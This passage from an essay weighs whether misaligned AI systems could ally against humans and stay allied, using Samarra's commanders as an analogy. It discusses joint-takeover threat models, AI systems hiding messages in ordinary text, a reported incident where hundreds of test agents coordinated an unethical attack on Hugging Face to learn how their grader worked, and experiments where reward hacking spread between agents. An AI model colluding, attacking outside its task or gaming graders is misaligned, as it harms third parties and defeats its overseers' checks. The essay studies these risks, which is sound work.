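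Today's AI systems cannot merge, and their ability to make binding agreements will probably improve gradually. Systems that took power before they could verify one another's goals would be in much the same position as the commanders. In *AI 2027*, for example, the two systems reach their understanding in 2028 but do not build Consensus-1 until 2029, while both countries arm as fast as they can. The scenario does not explain what keeps either system from cheating during that time.

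### Friends until they win

AI systems may be able to combine against people without merging. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes several ways they might do this. They could hide messages in ordinary text, or they might even cooperate without communicating. The essay argues that very good reasoners should come to reason alike, so each could predict what the others would do, much as two suspects who know each other well might invent the same alibi in separate rooms. Cooperation without communication works best between systems in similar positions. A system much stronger than its partners might gain from betraying them, and they would know that its position differed from theirs.

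The essay's main argument is an analogy with a tribe living between two industrial nations that both want its land and hate each other. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, and understand each other much better. One hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the other guesses what is happening and makes a better offer, and the tribe ends up with nothing. Powerful AI systems could likewise exchange many offers in the time it took people to discuss one.

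This convincingly explains why the strong might unite against the weak, but not why they would stay united. A reader of the essay compared an alliance of selfish AI systems to the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would almost certainly have fought one another if they had won. The killers of al-Mutawakkil similarly fought one another after his death.

### Can liars trust each other?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the idea that the only safe path is to build one well-behaved AI that dominates all the others. He would rather have many centres of power, with defences good enough that any attack would probably fail at least in part, so that an AI would hesitate to try one.

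In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Lukas Finnveden argued that if there were several superhuman systems, all misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead. He argued that one system could expose all the others, and people could reward it through legal institutions that they meant to uphold. AI systems planning a takeover would be lying and breaking the law to get power, so their promises to one another would be less believable. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

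Finnveden replied that the systems would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. If someone could show that arranging this was very difficult, Finnveden would consider a joint takeover meaningfully less likely.

The commanders of Samarra had this kind of bargaining power. Each had his own estates, and soldiers who might make trouble if anyone harmed him. But this protected a commander only as long as he kept his strength, and Salih lost most of his men in a single day. In the coalition model, too, three rivals who are safe together can become enemies when one of them gains followers. So Finnveden's systems would have to keep their power in balance for years after the victory. That might be easier if each could destroy something the others could not replace, but it would be harder if they were improving quickly, because a lead of a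 few months could then matter more than an army did in the 860s.

Davidson's argument about lying depends on whether AI systems can read one another's goals. Bugha could judge Baghir only by his conduct, but a system that could read another's goals would not need to worry about the lies the other had told people. If the systems lack that ability, Davidson is probably right that a successful conspiracy would leave its members with good reason to fear one another.

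People probably could not do any better. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superhuman system, and that any tools it gave them to do so would be rigged. Davidson was more hopeful, because an AI that values each additional resource less than the last might settle for a modest share that people could credibly offer. But he accepted that very capable systems would eventually learn to make useful deals with one another, and that people might well fail to make their own in time.

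### Seven hundred agents with a common aim

Some evidence about how AI systems behave in groups comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to study, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written in their reasoning.

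Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they wanted to trick the program that would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in, though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong singled out one agent that called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it.

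The agents sometimes handled power better than commanders such as Bugha and Baghir had. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing budget left. The newcomer later directed hundreds of others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it "the new boss" of a sprawling hierarchy, but METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In another case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A colleague announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked its colleague for taking over and held off on editing the file.

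Agents also took risks for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and recruiters pressured those with little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still hoped to pass thought of a risky way to collect information for the group, and others quickly tried it. But when its own turn came, it calculated that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit and withdrew.

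METR found only a few trades. In one, two agents each agreed to keep a process running for the other in case it crashed. This was a real agreement, but keeping it took little effort. Other arrangements broke down. Agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the rest about forty seconds to object to a risky plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents had set up signatures by the end of the period METR studied. A signature proves who made a promise, but not that the signer will keep it. Al-Musta'in had sought similar proof when he insisted on having his guarantee in al-Mu'tazz's own handwriting.

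These agents were more like members of one household than rival commanders, since most of the activity came from copies of a single unreleased model. They were also after something they could share. A trick that fooled the grader for one of them could have worked for all, whereas two commanders could not both have the revenue of Egypt.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR and could redact the report. The researchers had no access to the main model. Readers on LessWrong objected to these limits and to METR's heavy use of an OpenAI model that had played a part in the incident. Their criticism applies most to the questions of how common such behaviour is and how it arose, but the agents' messages leave little doubt that they cooperated on a large scale.

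### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a simpler kind of group behaviour under controlled conditions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and a rule against cheating to pass it. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents from six leading models. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In later ones, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

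An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Models also differed a great deal. All 84 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

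So agents can start breaking a rule together without agreeing to, as long as they can see one another do it. This gives some support to Christiano's worry that AI systems might join a revolt because they expect others to join. It could also weaken agreements between AI systems, because if one system broke a treaty and got away with it, others might follow, as the commanders did when killing a colleague brought rewards and no punishment.

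But the experiments did not test that. The agents were breaking a rule that people had set, and no teammate lost anything when one of them cheated. They may also have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass. The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

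Neither the July incident nor Vaid's experiments required AI systems to divide a prize that one of them could keep for itself. A closer test of the Samarra problem would give several different models conflicting goals and a prize they could win only by working together. The models would promise one another shares in advance. After they won, the experimenters would make one of them strong enough to take everything and see whether it still gave the others their shares. The experimenters could repeat the test with models that could inspect each other's goals, with a referee who punished cheats, and with no later rounds in which a reputation for honesty would help. Some doubt would remain even if a model always kept its promise, because it might have detected that it was in a test, and a prize in an experiment is a much smaller temptation than control of a government.
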